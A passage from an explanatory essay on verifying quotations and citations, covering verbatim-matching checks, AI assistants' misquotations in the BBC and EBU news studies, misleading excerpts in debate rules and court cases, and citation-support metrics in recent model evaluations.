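Searching the nine decisions for the words that Hersh attributed to them would have exposed the invented quotations, and a program can do the same search automatically. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, describe such a check in detail. They had models answer medical questions from four clinical guidelines and attach to each claim a short quotation, along with the identifier of the guideline section it came from. Their program accepted three grades of match:

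1. **Exact.** The quotation appears in the cited section character for character.
2. **Normalized.** The quotation appears once the program has converted both texts to a common form. It puts everything in lower case, makes curly quotation marks and dashes plain, reduces each run of spaces or line breaks to one space, and removes reference numbers, bullets and table formatting.
3. **Elided.** The quotation contains an ellipsis, and the pieces on either side of it appear in the section in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain.

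A quotation that meets none of these conditions fails. Checking doesn't require a model to interpret the text, so the same quotation always gets the same result.

A sentence from *Masson* shows what each grade lets through. Kennedy wrote that "Minor inaccuracies do not amount to falsity" so long as the substance of the charge is true. Suppose that a clean text of the opinion is the source and that five models quote from this sentence:

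| Quotation | Result |
|---|---|
| Minor inaccuracies do not amount to falsity | Passes as exact |
| minor inaccuracies do not amount to falsity | Passes as normalized |
| Minor inaccuracies do amount to falsity | Fails |
| Minor inaccuracies do … amount to falsity | Passes as elided |
| Minor inaccuracies … always … amount to falsity | Passes as elided |

The third quotation fails because "do amount" does not appear in the source, and converting the text to lower case doesn't restore the missing word. The check therefore catches the debate rule's example of distortion. But the fourth quotation omits the same word and passes, because both of its pieces appear in the source in the right order. In the fifth, a model has added the word "always", which the program ignores because it has only six letters.

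A developer could close this gap by dropping the elided grade, which would have the same effect as the NSDA's ban on ellipses. Few of the quotations in the study needed that grade. Alternatively, the developer could show the reader the omitted words. If a program keeps the grade, it should at least stop ignoring short pieces, since "not", "never" and "no" are short.

The program can also reject accurate quotations. In the official PDF of *Masson*, the word "burden" in the sentence before Kennedy's breaks across two lines, so text extraction produces "bur-" and then "den". A perfect quotation of the sentence would fail both the exact and the normalized match, because closing up spaces does not remove the hyphen. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided such problems by preparing their guidelines as plain text.

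Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, tested models that answer questions about scientific papers in PDF form. Because text from PDFs can contain broken words, stray spaces and joined letters, their matcher repairs these errors in both the quotation and the paper before comparing them. They decided against comparing the meaning of the two passages using numerical representations of the text, because an invented quotation on the right topic would score well.

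Imran and Solanky put the same 100 questions to eight models. Depending on the model, an average of 70.0% to 84.5% of quotations matched the paper. Results were worst on questions that required evidence from distant parts of a paper, where the lowest model score was 44.4%. They count every failure as a fabricated quotation, which is probably too harsh, since no repair procedure will catch all the errors that extraction introduces.

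A model's verbatim rate also varies between tests. GPT-5.4 scored 83.4% here and 97.4% in the clinical study, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 84.5% here and 69.0% in the clinical study. The tests used different documents, instructions and matching rules, so a model's rate means little without those details.

A text search cannot check every quotation. If an assistant answers in Lithuanian and quotes a speech given in English, none of the words will match, however good the translation is. Checking a quotation from an interview requires a recording or transcript. As with the half-quotation from *Mata*, a match also does not show what the writer left out. Even the first quotation in the table omits Kennedy's condition.

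### Quotations in AI answers about the news

Journalists have checked assistants' quotations by hand. In the first large check, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them about the news. According to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited.

The BBC then joined the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, for a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of the same four assistants and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists checked whether each direct quotation matched the wording of the cited source and named the right speaker. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations,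 12% had significant problems with them. Gemini did worst, at 20%, and Copilot best, at 4%, though Copilot also quoted least.

The difference between the BBC's 13% and the EBU's 12% doesn't show that assistants improved, because the BBC counted quotations and the EBU counted answers. An answer with one bad quotation and four good ones counts as one bad answer in the EBU's figure, but as one bad quotation out of five in the BBC's. The EBU figure also leaves out problems that the journalists considered minor. When the BBC compared its own results from the two rounds, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems of any kind fell from 31% to 25%, but the report gives no such comparison for quotations.

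The examples are more informative than the totals because they show different kinds of error. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the leader of the Unite union as saying that its members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity changed almost every important word and made the quotation blander, but kept her point. A debater who read out Perplexity's version would have committed distortion, while a court applying *Masson* would probably find no material change. The same answer also included, under the heading "Key Quotes", a statement attributed to a council spokesperson that the BBC's journalists could not find anywhere.

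Perplexity made a more serious change to a European Parliament statement about Türkiye. The original said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity's version said that they "remain unmet". This turned a refusal to relax the criteria into a finding that Türkiye had not met them. The change would probably be material under either standard.

ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's reviewer noted that several news outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only that word in quotation marks, and suspected that this was the source of the error. If so, the model moved the closing quotation mark two words to the right and attributed a reporter's words to Trudeau. A verbatim check that ignored punctuation would miss this.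 A check could catch it only if it kept the quotation marks and tested whether the quoted words were inside them in the source.

The journalists collected these answers in May and June 2025, from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, however, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 findings.

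In one error from the study, ChatGPT quoted the source's words exactly but named the wrong speaker. It said Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair", but the article it cited attributed those words to Yulia Svyrydenko, his economy minister. The quotation would pass the verbatim check, and it isn't distortion under the NSDA's definition because ChatGPT didn't add or delete any words. To catch the error, a checker has to read the sentence around the quotation and see who is speaking.

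## Accurate words, misleading excerpt

A writer can quote every word correctly, name the right author and still misrepresent the source. If a lawyer quotes Justice Kennedy's line in *Masson* about minor inaccuracies but omits his condition that the substance be true, the judge will think Kennedy excused small errors unconditionally. Writers can also mislead by stopping before a sentence that hurts their case, by cutting a word such as "usually" from the middle, or by quoting a view that the author describes only to reject. The verbatim check misses most of this because the text that would correct the reader's impression is outside the quotation marks.

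A workable test is to imagine one person who reads only the excerpt and another who reads the full passage. If they would disagree about the author's position on the point the excerpt is quoted to support, the excerpt is misleading.

The test has to be applied to the specific claim an excerpt is used to support, because every excerpt leaves something out. Suppose an economist supports a tariff but concedes that it has made washing machines more expensive. An opponent of the tariff can fairly quote the concession to show that prices rose, since readers of the excerpt and readers of the whole article would agree that the economist thinks so. Quoting it to show that the economist opposes the tariff would be misleading, because anyone who had read the whole article would know that the economist supports it.

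How much text counts as the full passage depends on the author. Most writers reject a view within a sentence or two of stating it, but a philosopher may present an opponent's case for a whole chapter before rejecting it.

### What debaters must leave on the page

The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) deals with misleading excerpts mainly by keeping the omitted words where the opponent can find them. Because it bans internal ellipses, the words a debater skips when she reads a card aloud stay in the written card. Rule 7.1.G requires her to mark which parts she read, usually by underlining or highlighting them or by shrinking the rest. She must also make it audible where the quotation starts and ends, with a clear pause or a phrase such as "quote/unquote". If she claims to have read all the highlighted text but skipped some of it, she has committed the violation called clipping.

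An opponent who suspects that the card itself starts or stops in a convenient place can ask for the original source, and the pages before and after the quotation would usually show whether it does. But the rules also let the debater hand over a debate camp's file, which may contain only the card and so give the opponent no further context.

These rules make omissions visible but don't clearly forbid misleading ones. Suppose a card quotes an economist's sentence, "The tariff will not reduce imports", and a debater underlines and reads every word except "not". The judge hears the opposite of what the economist wrote. Yet the rule on distortion concerns words added to or deleted from "the textual evidence itself", and the card still has the "not". She hasn't clipped, because she read everything she underlined, and she hasn't used an ellipsis. A judge could apply the general duty to use evidence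 in good faith, but none of the specific violations clearly fits. The rules depend on an opponent to look at the page and point out the skipped word.

Coaches fill some of the gap. David Weeks, in a guide to cards for the website Debate Central, tells students never to leave "not" out of the underlined text. He gives the same warning about words that change the strength of a statement, such as "generally", "sometimes" and "might". These are easier to lose than "not" because removing them doesn't reverse the sentence's meaning. If an economist wrote that a tariff might reduce imports, an excerpt without "might" would keep her topic and most of her words, but it would make her sound certain of something she had only thought possible.

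*Debate Definitions*, from the Christian speech and debate league NCFCA, defines evidence distortion to include using part of a quotation so that "it is no longer consistent with the author's position throughout the entire article", unless the debater makes this clear to the listener. A debater who skipped the "not" would plainly be guilty of distortion, even with the word still on the page, because the listener can't see the page.

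The league also requires the card itself to include the surrounding text, usually the whole paragraph. The NCFCA's *Lincoln-Douglas Value Debate Event Rules* (2026) require enough of it to verify that the card follows the author's intent, and the unread words must be "easily readable". The 8-point type in the NSDA's handout for beginners might not meet that standard. In the sample cards in the NCFCA's *Evidence Citation Guidelines* (2024), the debater underlines only the words she will read.

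A full paragraph will usually include the "however" that a shorter excerpt would lose, but it won't help if the author describes a view in one paragraph and rejects it in the next. The NCFCA's entire-article standard covers that case, but an opponent who has only the card can't apply it.

That standard is also stricter than the test with two readers. The economist's concession about washing machines conflicts with her overall support for the tariff, so an NCFCA debater who quotes it should tell the judge that she supports the tariff, even if he is only arguing about prices. This is probably a good rule for spoken debate, because the disclosure takes one sentence and listeners tend to assume that an author quoted against a policy opposes it.

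### *Precision Specialty Metals*

Courts have no general rule on how much context a lawyer must quote, but the Federal Circuit's *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. U.S.* (2003) shows that a lawyer can face consequences for quoting too little. The case concerned the meaning of "forthwith".

Precision Specialty Metals was suing the United States for a refund of customs duties on exported steel. In May 2000, the government asked for another 30 days to answer the company's motion for judgment. Judge Wallach of the Court of International Trade refused and told the government to file its answer "forthwith". The government filed 12 days later. He struck the answer as late and gave judgment to the company. Mikki Graves Walser, a Justice Department lawyer, then wrote a motion asking him to reconsider. She argued that "forthwith" was ambiguous and that the government had complied, quoting a law dictionary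 and several judicial opinions in support.

One of the opinions, *City of New York v. McAllister Brothers, Inc* (Lumbard, 1960), was about a Navy derrick that allegedly damaged the Brooklyn Bridge while under tow. Lumbard wrote that "forthwith" means at once, or "as soon as the object may be accomplished by reasonable exertion". Walser quoted this sentence but left out the next, in which Lumbard cited the Supreme Court's statement in an older case, *Dickerman*, that the word usually means "within twenty-four hours" in matters of practice and pleading.

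Walser also quoted Justice Thomas's dissent in *Henderson v. United States*. Thomas wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court had "never undertaken to define 'forthwith' as it is used in the SAA". The SAA is the Suits in Admiralty Act, which governs maritime claims against the government. Walser left out the last seven words, which made Thomas seem to say that the Court had never defined "forthwith" at all. She also left out the end of the passage, where he refers the reader to *Dickerman*.

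Each omission made the others harder to notice. The judge would have learned from either Lumbard's next sentence or Thomas's reference to *Dickerman* that the Supreme Court had discussed the word. Even the seven missing words would have been a hint that the Court might have defined it elsewhere. Someone who read only the motion would conclude that the Supreme Court had left the question open and that 12 days was arguable, although the two opinions together show that the usual meaning for court papers was about a day.

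Walser also bolded some of Thomas's words without saying that the emphasis was hers, although she had said so when she emphasized part of the *McAllister* quotation. The Federal Circuit observed that a reader comparing the two quotations would assume that Thomas had supplied the emphasis. This was the mildest of the faults because it affects what Thomas appears to stress more than what he appears to believe.

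The verbatim check described earlier, with its exact, normalized and elided grades, would have missed most of this:

| What the motion left out | Result of a verbatim check |
|---|---|
| The *McAllister* sentence about 24 hours | Passes as exact |
| "as it is used in the SAA" | Passes as elided if an ellipsis marks the gap, and otherwise fails |
| Thomas's reference to *Dickerman* | Passes, because the quotation simply ends sooner |
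| A note that the bold type was added | Passes, because the program compares characters and ignores the typeface |

Only the cut inside Thomas's sentence could fail, and adding an ellipsis would be enough to make it pass. Readers would then know that words are missing, but not that those words limit the whole sentence.

Sharon Prost, a judge on the *Precision* panel, later dealt with an omission that no ellipsis marked. In 2015, as chief judge of the same court, she found that the International Trade Commission had dropped the phrase "in the importation of goods" when quoting a Senate report. The omission helped the commission argue that electronic transmissions count as "articles" under a trade statute. Above the Law's *Judge Loses Patience With Government's Sloppy Work* (2015) quotes her calling the omission "highly misleading", both because the phrase was a key part of the quotation and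 because nothing showed that it was gone. A verbatim check would have caught the commission's version, but it would have passed a version with an ellipsis, which would still have lacked the key phrase.

Walser could have pointed out that the Fifth Circuit (1994) stopped quoting *McAllister* at the same place in another admiralty suit and agreed that "forthwith" had no uniform definition, but the missing sentence bore more directly on her claim. The Fifth Circuit was comparing how different appeals courts had defined the word for serving papers under the Suits in Admiralty Act, while Walser was defending a late filing in ordinary litigation by telling a judge that the word had no settled meaning.

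Walser could also have quoted the sentence and reasonably argued that "usually" leaves room for exceptions. Lumbard did not treat 24 hours as a fixed limit. He said that even if the statute allowed more time than *Dickerman* suggested, McAllister's two-month delay was too long. By omitting the sentence, Walser kept the judge from weighing that argument.

Judge Wallach (2000) found the sentence and, in his ruling on the motion that September in *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. United States of America*, called it "particularly instructive" and rejected the government's reading of his order. He noted that the government's lawyer had told him in May that she understood "forthwith" to mean immediately, and that a lawyer who is unsure about an order can ask. The government still got much of what it wanted, because the judge agreed to consider the company's case on its merits, found that important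 facts were in dispute and withdrew the company's victory.

Walser had to answer for the quotations separately. The judge first said he believed she had tried to mislead him, and he considered holding her in contempt. After hearing her explanation, he decided not to find bad faith. He still ruled that she had violated his court's version of Rule 11, because her brief "omitted directly relevant language from what was represented as precedential authority", and he formally reprimanded her. The Federal Circuit upheld the reprimand. A lawyer can therefore break the rule with a misleading excerpt even if she did not intend to mislead anyone, which makes the case a better guide to language models than one about deliberate deceit.

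### Adding the missing words

Trial courts have a milder remedy for a misleading excerpt, the rule of completeness, which lets the other side supply the rest. Bouck (2025) gives the example of a defendant who confesses, "The murder weapon was mine", and adds that he had sold it months earlier. If the prosecutor gives the jury only the first half, the jurors will think he admitted owning the weapon at the time of the murder.

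If a prosecutor introduces only the first half of a statement, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the defense have the second half introduced immediately. More generally, when one party introduces all or part of a statement, the other may insist on adding the rest, or a different statement, if it "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". The judge doesn't need to decide whether the prosecutor meant to mislead. The first half stays in evidence, so the jury hears both.

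Until a 2023 amendment, the party that had created the false impression could sometimes block the correction, because some judges excluded the remainder as hearsay (an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts). *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023) reprints the drafting committee's explanation that a party that presents a distortion forfeits the right to object to the words that would correct it. The amendment also extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements, although the party that wants to add one must prove that someone made it.

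The rule lets in more of what the speaker said only if the excerpt created a false impression and the additional words correct it. The committee's example is a suspect who denies a crime and later admits it. The prosecutor may introduce the admission without the denial, because the jury correctly understands that the suspect eventually admitted the crime. The test with two readers gives the same result, since a reader who knew about the earlier denial might trust the admission less but would still understand it to mean the same thing.

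Rule 106 covers evidence at trial, so it would not have applied to Walser's motion. In an exchange of briefs, the other side can supply the missing context without a rule by quoting the next sentence. A debater can read out the words her opponent skipped. A program that shows model quotations could display the sentences before and after each one, without having to determine whether the quotation is misleading.

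Completion works well in court partly because the other party has a strong reason to look for the missing words and often knows where they are. The murder defendant, for example, remembers what he said about selling the weapon. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has no opponent to check the excerpt, and may not read the extra sentences even if the program shows them.

### Views that belong to someone else

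Authors often describe views they don't hold, such as when they set out an objection before answering it, explain what their critics think, or report both sides of a dispute. A debater who quotes such a passage as the author's own opinion is using what the NSDA calls a straw argument.

Rule 7.2.D defines a straw argument as a position that an author introduces "for the purpose of refuting, discrediting or characterizing it". A debater violates the rule by incorrectly asserting that the author endorses that position. Because the definition includes "characterizing", the rule covers a survey article that explains what opponents of a tariff believe without taking a side, as well as an article that attacks those beliefs. This matters for language models because many of the sources they quote, including news reports and literature reviews, consist largely of other people's views.

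Judicial opinions contain many such passages because judges usually describe an argument before they rule on it. In *McAllister*, Lumbard summarized the towing company's two arguments. The second was that because the company had served its papers on the government before the legal deadline for suing, "it was service 'forthwith.'" Lumbard called this argument insubstantial and ruled against the company. A lawyer could quote those four words, cite the opinion correctly and present them as the court's holding. The quotation would be accurate, but the court would appear to have decided the opposite of what it did.

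Quoting a dissent as the court's holding is a slightly different mistake. The main dispute in *Henderson* was whether a general procedural rule, Rule 4(j), had replaced the old requirement to serve papers on the government forthwith. The majority held that it had. Thomas wrote in dissent that the rule "does not displace the service requirement". These words state his own view, so it is fair to attribute them to him, but a writer who introduces them with "the Supreme Court held" presents the losing view as the law. Lawyers avoid this by adding "Thomas, J., dissenting" after the citation.

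The same dissent also contains a straw argument in the debaters' sense. Thomas says that once the majority has taken a certain step, the conclusion that Rule 4(j) displaces the old requirement "would appear to flow naturally". His next sentence is "But that is not the case." A debater who quoted the first sentence under Thomas's name and left out the second would make him appear to agree with the majority.

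A debater who acknowledges a straw argument when she first reads it aloud has not misrepresented anything, because the debate rule requires only that the listener know whose position it is. She might say, "Smith, who rejects this view, describes it as follows." Quoting a critic this way can be worthwhile, because a careful critic sometimes explains a position better than its supporters do.

The wording is also lenient about unchallenged straw arguments. The rule's note says that a debater who fails to acknowledge a straw argument commits a violation if the opponent questions it. Read literally, this means that a straw argument nobody questions is not a violation. The opponent can stop the round over distortion, non-existent evidence or clipping, but not over a straw argument, because Rule 7.3.C does not list it among the formal allegations. She has to raise it like any other argument, and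 if the judge agrees, the debater loses the round. The drafters may have treated straw arguments differently because deciding what an author believes takes more reading than noticing a missing word.

Weeks tells students to watch for the phrases "It is often said that" and "[Person X] argues that". A program could search for such phrases just before a quotation. It would catch the *McAllister* example, which follows the words "Appellant argues". It would probably miss the passage from Thomas, where the rejection comes after the quoted words, and it would wrongly flag cases where an author reported an argument and agreed with it.

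### What researchers have measured

In South Korea, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to automatically detect out-of-context quotations in newspaper headlines. Their paper, *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, calls a quotation "contextomized" if the headline changed the meaning of what the speaker had said, and "modified" if it changed only the wording. In one example, a financial expert had said that the country might end up like Greece if it did not maintain its fiscal health. The headline dropped the condition and turned his warning into a prediction: "A debt crisis, like Greece, is on the horizon".

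Two journalism students labeled the headlines after two weeks of training. On a trial set of 200 articles, their agreement score was 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement. This suggests that trained people can agree on whether a quotation changes the meaning, which is encouraging for any test of misleading excerpts. The final collection had 1,600 headlines, 814 contextomized and 786 modified.

The team then trained a program to represent each quotation as a list of numbers. The training made the numbers for a headline's quotation similar to those for the best-matching quotation in the article and different from those for the others. A second, smaller program compared the matched pair and classified whether the meaning had changed. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.754 for BERT, a standard language model of the time, after training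 on the same task. Some of the false alarms came from headlines that joined two remarks. One headline quoted a person as complaining of "Prison-like conditions" and "Poor food". These were fair versions of two separate statements, but the program compared the headline with only one of them.

Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about exact excerpts. The researchers left out headlines whose quotation appeared identically in the article, because a simple text search could identify those. The program also didn't process the sentences around a quotation, so it could not have detected that a speaker was describing someone else's opinion. The study is better evidence about meaning-changing paraphrases inside quotation marks, which the debate rules would treat as distortion.

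Few studies have tested recent language models on misleading excerpts, and none seems to report how often a model's exact quotations omit an important qualifier or present a rejected view as the author's own. The 2025 and 2026 work on model quotations has mostly checked whether the words appear in the source. The EBU's journalists also checked whether assistants named the right speaker, but a quotation from *McAllister* that stopped where Walser's did would pass both checks. Nobody yet knows whether models make this mistake more or less often than lawyers and debaters do.

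Judicial opinions would be good material for such a test because they state losing arguments at length and usually make clear which side the judge took. Researchers could ask a model to support a series of claims with exact quotations from a set of opinions. One group of readers would see only the quotations, another would see the full passages, and both would say what the court had decided on each point. The researchers would then measure how often the two groups disagreed. Careful readers of the same text also disagree sometimes, so a third group would need to read the full passages too, to show how much disagreement is normal.

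They should also vary the distance between the quotation and the words that correct it. Dropping "usually" from a sentence is a mistake in handling text the model was given. If the source rejects the quoted claim two pages later but the model received only one paragraph, a developer would fix the problem by giving it more of the document.

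## Claims that go further than the cited source

When a writer paraphrases a source or only cites it, readers have no exact words to search for. The writer may have changed "might" to "will", applied a finding about diabetics to everyone, or added a detail that isn't in the source. To catch these errors, someone has to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim, meaning that the passage, fairly read, establishes it. Support can be full, partial or absent. Partial support is the hardest to notice because the source is on the right subject and contains some of what the writer claims.

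### The paraphrase rule

Under Rule 7.1.D in the National Speech & Debate Association's manual, a debater who paraphrases must meet "the same standard of citation and accuracy" as one who reads out the whole text. Her paraphrase must restate a single idea from one specific portion of a source. She may summarize a whole book or study only if the information is widely considered common knowledge. For example, she can mention social contract theory in general without a source, but she needs the text if she refers to "John Locke's Social Contract".

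This limit makes paraphrases checkable. The debater has to highlight the lines she is restating, and nobody can highlight the lines that prove what a 300-page book argues overall. Stoa, another debate league, had no such limit when it added rules on summaries for the 2024–25 season, and debaters began treating summaries as another type of evidence. The league then removed the rules and stated that summarizing written material "is not, in and of itself, evidence". A chatbot that sums up a long report in one sentence and cites the whole report does what both leagues discourage.

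The NSDA manual is less clear about what happens when a debater highlights the right lines but restates them wrongly. Distortion concerns words added to or deleted from the text itself, so it doesn't apply here. The opponent's best argument is probably that the source "does not contain the evidence cited", which is a form of non-existent evidence. *District-Specific Reminders* defines evidence to include facts and statistics, so a debater who paraphrases "12%" as "20%" has cited a statistic that isn't in the source. A vaguer exaggeration, such as "around the world" in the headline of the card quoting Tom Lantos, is harder to fit under any of the violations. An opponent can still attack it in a speech, since the rules let debaters question evidence without making a formal allegation.

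### *Leiske v. Kidd*

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* was a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The defendants reported that a brief the plaintiffs had filed five days earlier contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted the next day that he had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version in January 2026, but Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that he had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

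One of the surviving sentences cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* to support the claim that Delaware courts recognize fiduciaries' financial interests as almost always matching those of the organizations they serve. Will found no such idea in the decision. The citation seems plausible because *Perconti* is real and concerns a related subject, the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

Rollo stopped claiming that the courts had used those words when he deleted the quotation marks, but he still attributed the same ideas to the courts. He also made the errors harder to find, because a paraphrase need not share any words with its source, so failing to find its wording there doesn't show that it is wrong. The debate rule avoids this problem because it requires the same accuracy with or without quotation marks.

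Rollo then wrote to the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Will ordered him to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the propositions, and whether he had read the opinions when he made the correction. She relied on Delaware's version of Rule 11 because a rule that no court has adopted, like an invented case, is not "existing law". Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that in November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself, although his clients had won the fee dispute.

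Other courts have objected to the same fault. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, Will (2025) had already told a litigant that some of his authorities "do not stand for the cited propositions". The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had violated Rule 11 by signing filings with "fabricated and misrepresented legal authority". Three of the errors in *Fletcher* were citations of real cases for points those cases did not contain.

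A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where two lawyers had cited authorities that did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. Their opponent had flagged only one problem, a quotation that was not in the cited opinion. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that lawyers find false quotations more easily than false descriptions.

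The UNC Law Library reports that Lexis, a legal database, plans to explain what kind of hallucination a court decision discusses. One of Lexis's four kinds is a fictional holding attributed to a real, correctly cited case.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually measure support one sentence at a time, because a single answer can mix supported and unsupported claims. The two standard measures are citation recall and citation precision. *Wyvern* (2026), a paper on a system that writes reports from sources, gives the formulas:

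- **Citation recall** = sentences that their citations, taken together, support ÷ all sentences.
- **Citation precision** = citations that count ÷ all citations.

A citation counts toward precision only if all the sentence's citations together support the sentence. The citation must also either support the sentence on its own or be necessary, meaning that the remaining citations would not support the sentence without it. Counting necessary citations gives credit to sources that each support part of a claim.

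Suppose a model has three invented sources about a tariff on washing machines:

- **A:** "Washing machine prices rose 12% in the year after the tariff."
- **B:** "Washing machine imports fell by a third in the year after the tariff."
- **C:** "Domestic manufacturers hired 1,800 workers after the tariff."

It writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
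| In the year after the tariff, washing machine prices rose 12% and imports fell by a third. | A, B | Yes | A and B |
| Domestic manufacturers hired 1,800 workers after the tariff. | A, C | Yes | C |
| The new jobs more than made up for the higher prices. | A, C | No | None |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, because the citations support two of the three sentences. Precision is 3/6, or 50%, because three of the six citations count. Both citations in the first sentence count because each supports a part that the other doesn't. In the second, only C counts, because it supports the whole sentence and A adds nothing. The third sentence goes further than its sources. They report the jobs and the prices but don't weigh one against the other, so neither citation counts, even though both are relevant.

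The name "recall" is a little misleading, because the word usually means the share of relevant items that a search has found. Here a model can score 100% without citing the best sources, as long as the sources it does cite support what it wrote.

Citation recall follows from a test in *Measuring attribution in natural language generation models* (Rashkin et al., 2023), which set out how people could judge whether an identified source supports a statement. Later researchers automated that judgment with a natural-language-inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. They also began testing each citation separately, which gave citation precision. *Enabling large language models to generate text with citations* (Gao et al., 2023) used both measures in a benchmark called ALCE, and many later studies used the same measures.

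### CiteEval's objection

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that a yes-or-no judgment of support is a poor measure of citation quality. In one example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. If the script explains inertia correctly, the citation gets a full recall score, even if the model also had a physics book or an encyclopedia page, which it should have cited instead.

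They also object that the standard measures can be too harsh. A source that supports most of a sentence gets the lowest precision score even when no better source exists, although it would help a reader more than no citation. Some sentences shouldn't need a citation, such as one that repeats the user's question or draws a conclusion from earlier sentences. For example, one answer in their data includes a calculation that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories. That number doesn't need its own source if the answer has already cited the figures used to calculate it.

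To build a better test, the team had people rate the citations in 1,200 answers from four models on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters gave 62.0% of the rated statements a 5 and 10.3% a 1. More than a quarter fell in between, and a yes-or-no judgment has to count each of these as a yes or a no.

CiteEval then compared automatic measures with the human ratings by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. For single statements, the correlation was 0.409 for the older version of citation recall and 0.731 for CiteEval's own measure. But CiteEval's measure used GPT-4o, while the older one used T5-XXL, a much earlier model. Another measure of recall, also run on GPT-4o, reached 0.607, so the better model probably explains a good part of the gap. CiteEval's measure also had an advantage because the raters followed CiteEval's guidelines, which included considering things like redundant citations.

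The objection about partial support is the strongest one here. A source's credibility matters to readers, but it doesn't determine whether a claim goes further than the source. A lawyer who cites an obscure case that establishes her point has not misrepresented the case, even if a better-known one was available.

### The Johns Hopkins clinical study

Zhang and colleagues, whose verbatim check appeared earlier, allowed for partial support in their study at Johns Hopkins University. They tested 14 models from six developers on 222 medical questions. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions from each of 74 subsections in four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss a decision with a patient. Another model chose the relevant guideline sections once, so all 14 models answered from the same text. They had to write two or three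 short sentences and attach a quotation to each claim.

The team passed every claim through a series of checks that it calls a claim funnel:

1. A model picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checked whether each claim had a citation.
3. The verbatim check tested whether the quotation appeared in the cited section.
4. A model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether the quotations supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it.

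The judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, so it assessed whether a reader could confirm the claim without opening the guideline.

The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of each model's claims. The last column adds claims for which a later search of the same guideline sections found the missing evidence.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | After the search |
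|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Many claims from the two weakest models failed early in the evaluation. GPT-4.1 mini often put all its citations at the end of an answer, where the program credited them only to the last claim. By contrast, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the verbatim check, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

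Almost all the remaining Opus 5 claims had partial support. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counseled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation it cited covered the dose and the purpose but not when to start. The team calls this an unsupported addition, and 347 of the 401 Opus 5 claims that had a verbatim quotation but lacked full support were of this type. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than the quotation did, nine applied a recommendation to more people than the quotation did, and five presented an association as a cause.

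Researchers also make claims broader than their sources support. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that even the best systems tested on ALCE gave complete supporting citations for only about half of answers. Gao and colleagues gave that figure for only one of their datasets, which consists of questions from the Reddit forum ELI5.

Sentence length explains part of the gap between models. A long sentence makes more points, and it lacks full support if even one of them is unsupported. More than half of the Opus 5 claims with a verbatim quotation were at least 35 words long. Only 28.1% of those were fully supported, compared with 59.3% of its claims under 25 words. But GPT-5.4 had higher rates of full support at both lengths, with 81.0% for short claims and 72.1% for long ones.

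The results also depended on the prompt. When the team asked for a passage that supports every point in the claim, instead of a "SHORT verbatim passage" as in the original prompt, full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Opus 5's headline figure of 37.1% was also the lowest of three runs with the original prompt. The other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%. Opus 5 still did much worse than GPT-5.4 in every version, but 37.1% understates how well it usually did.

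### When the quotation is too short

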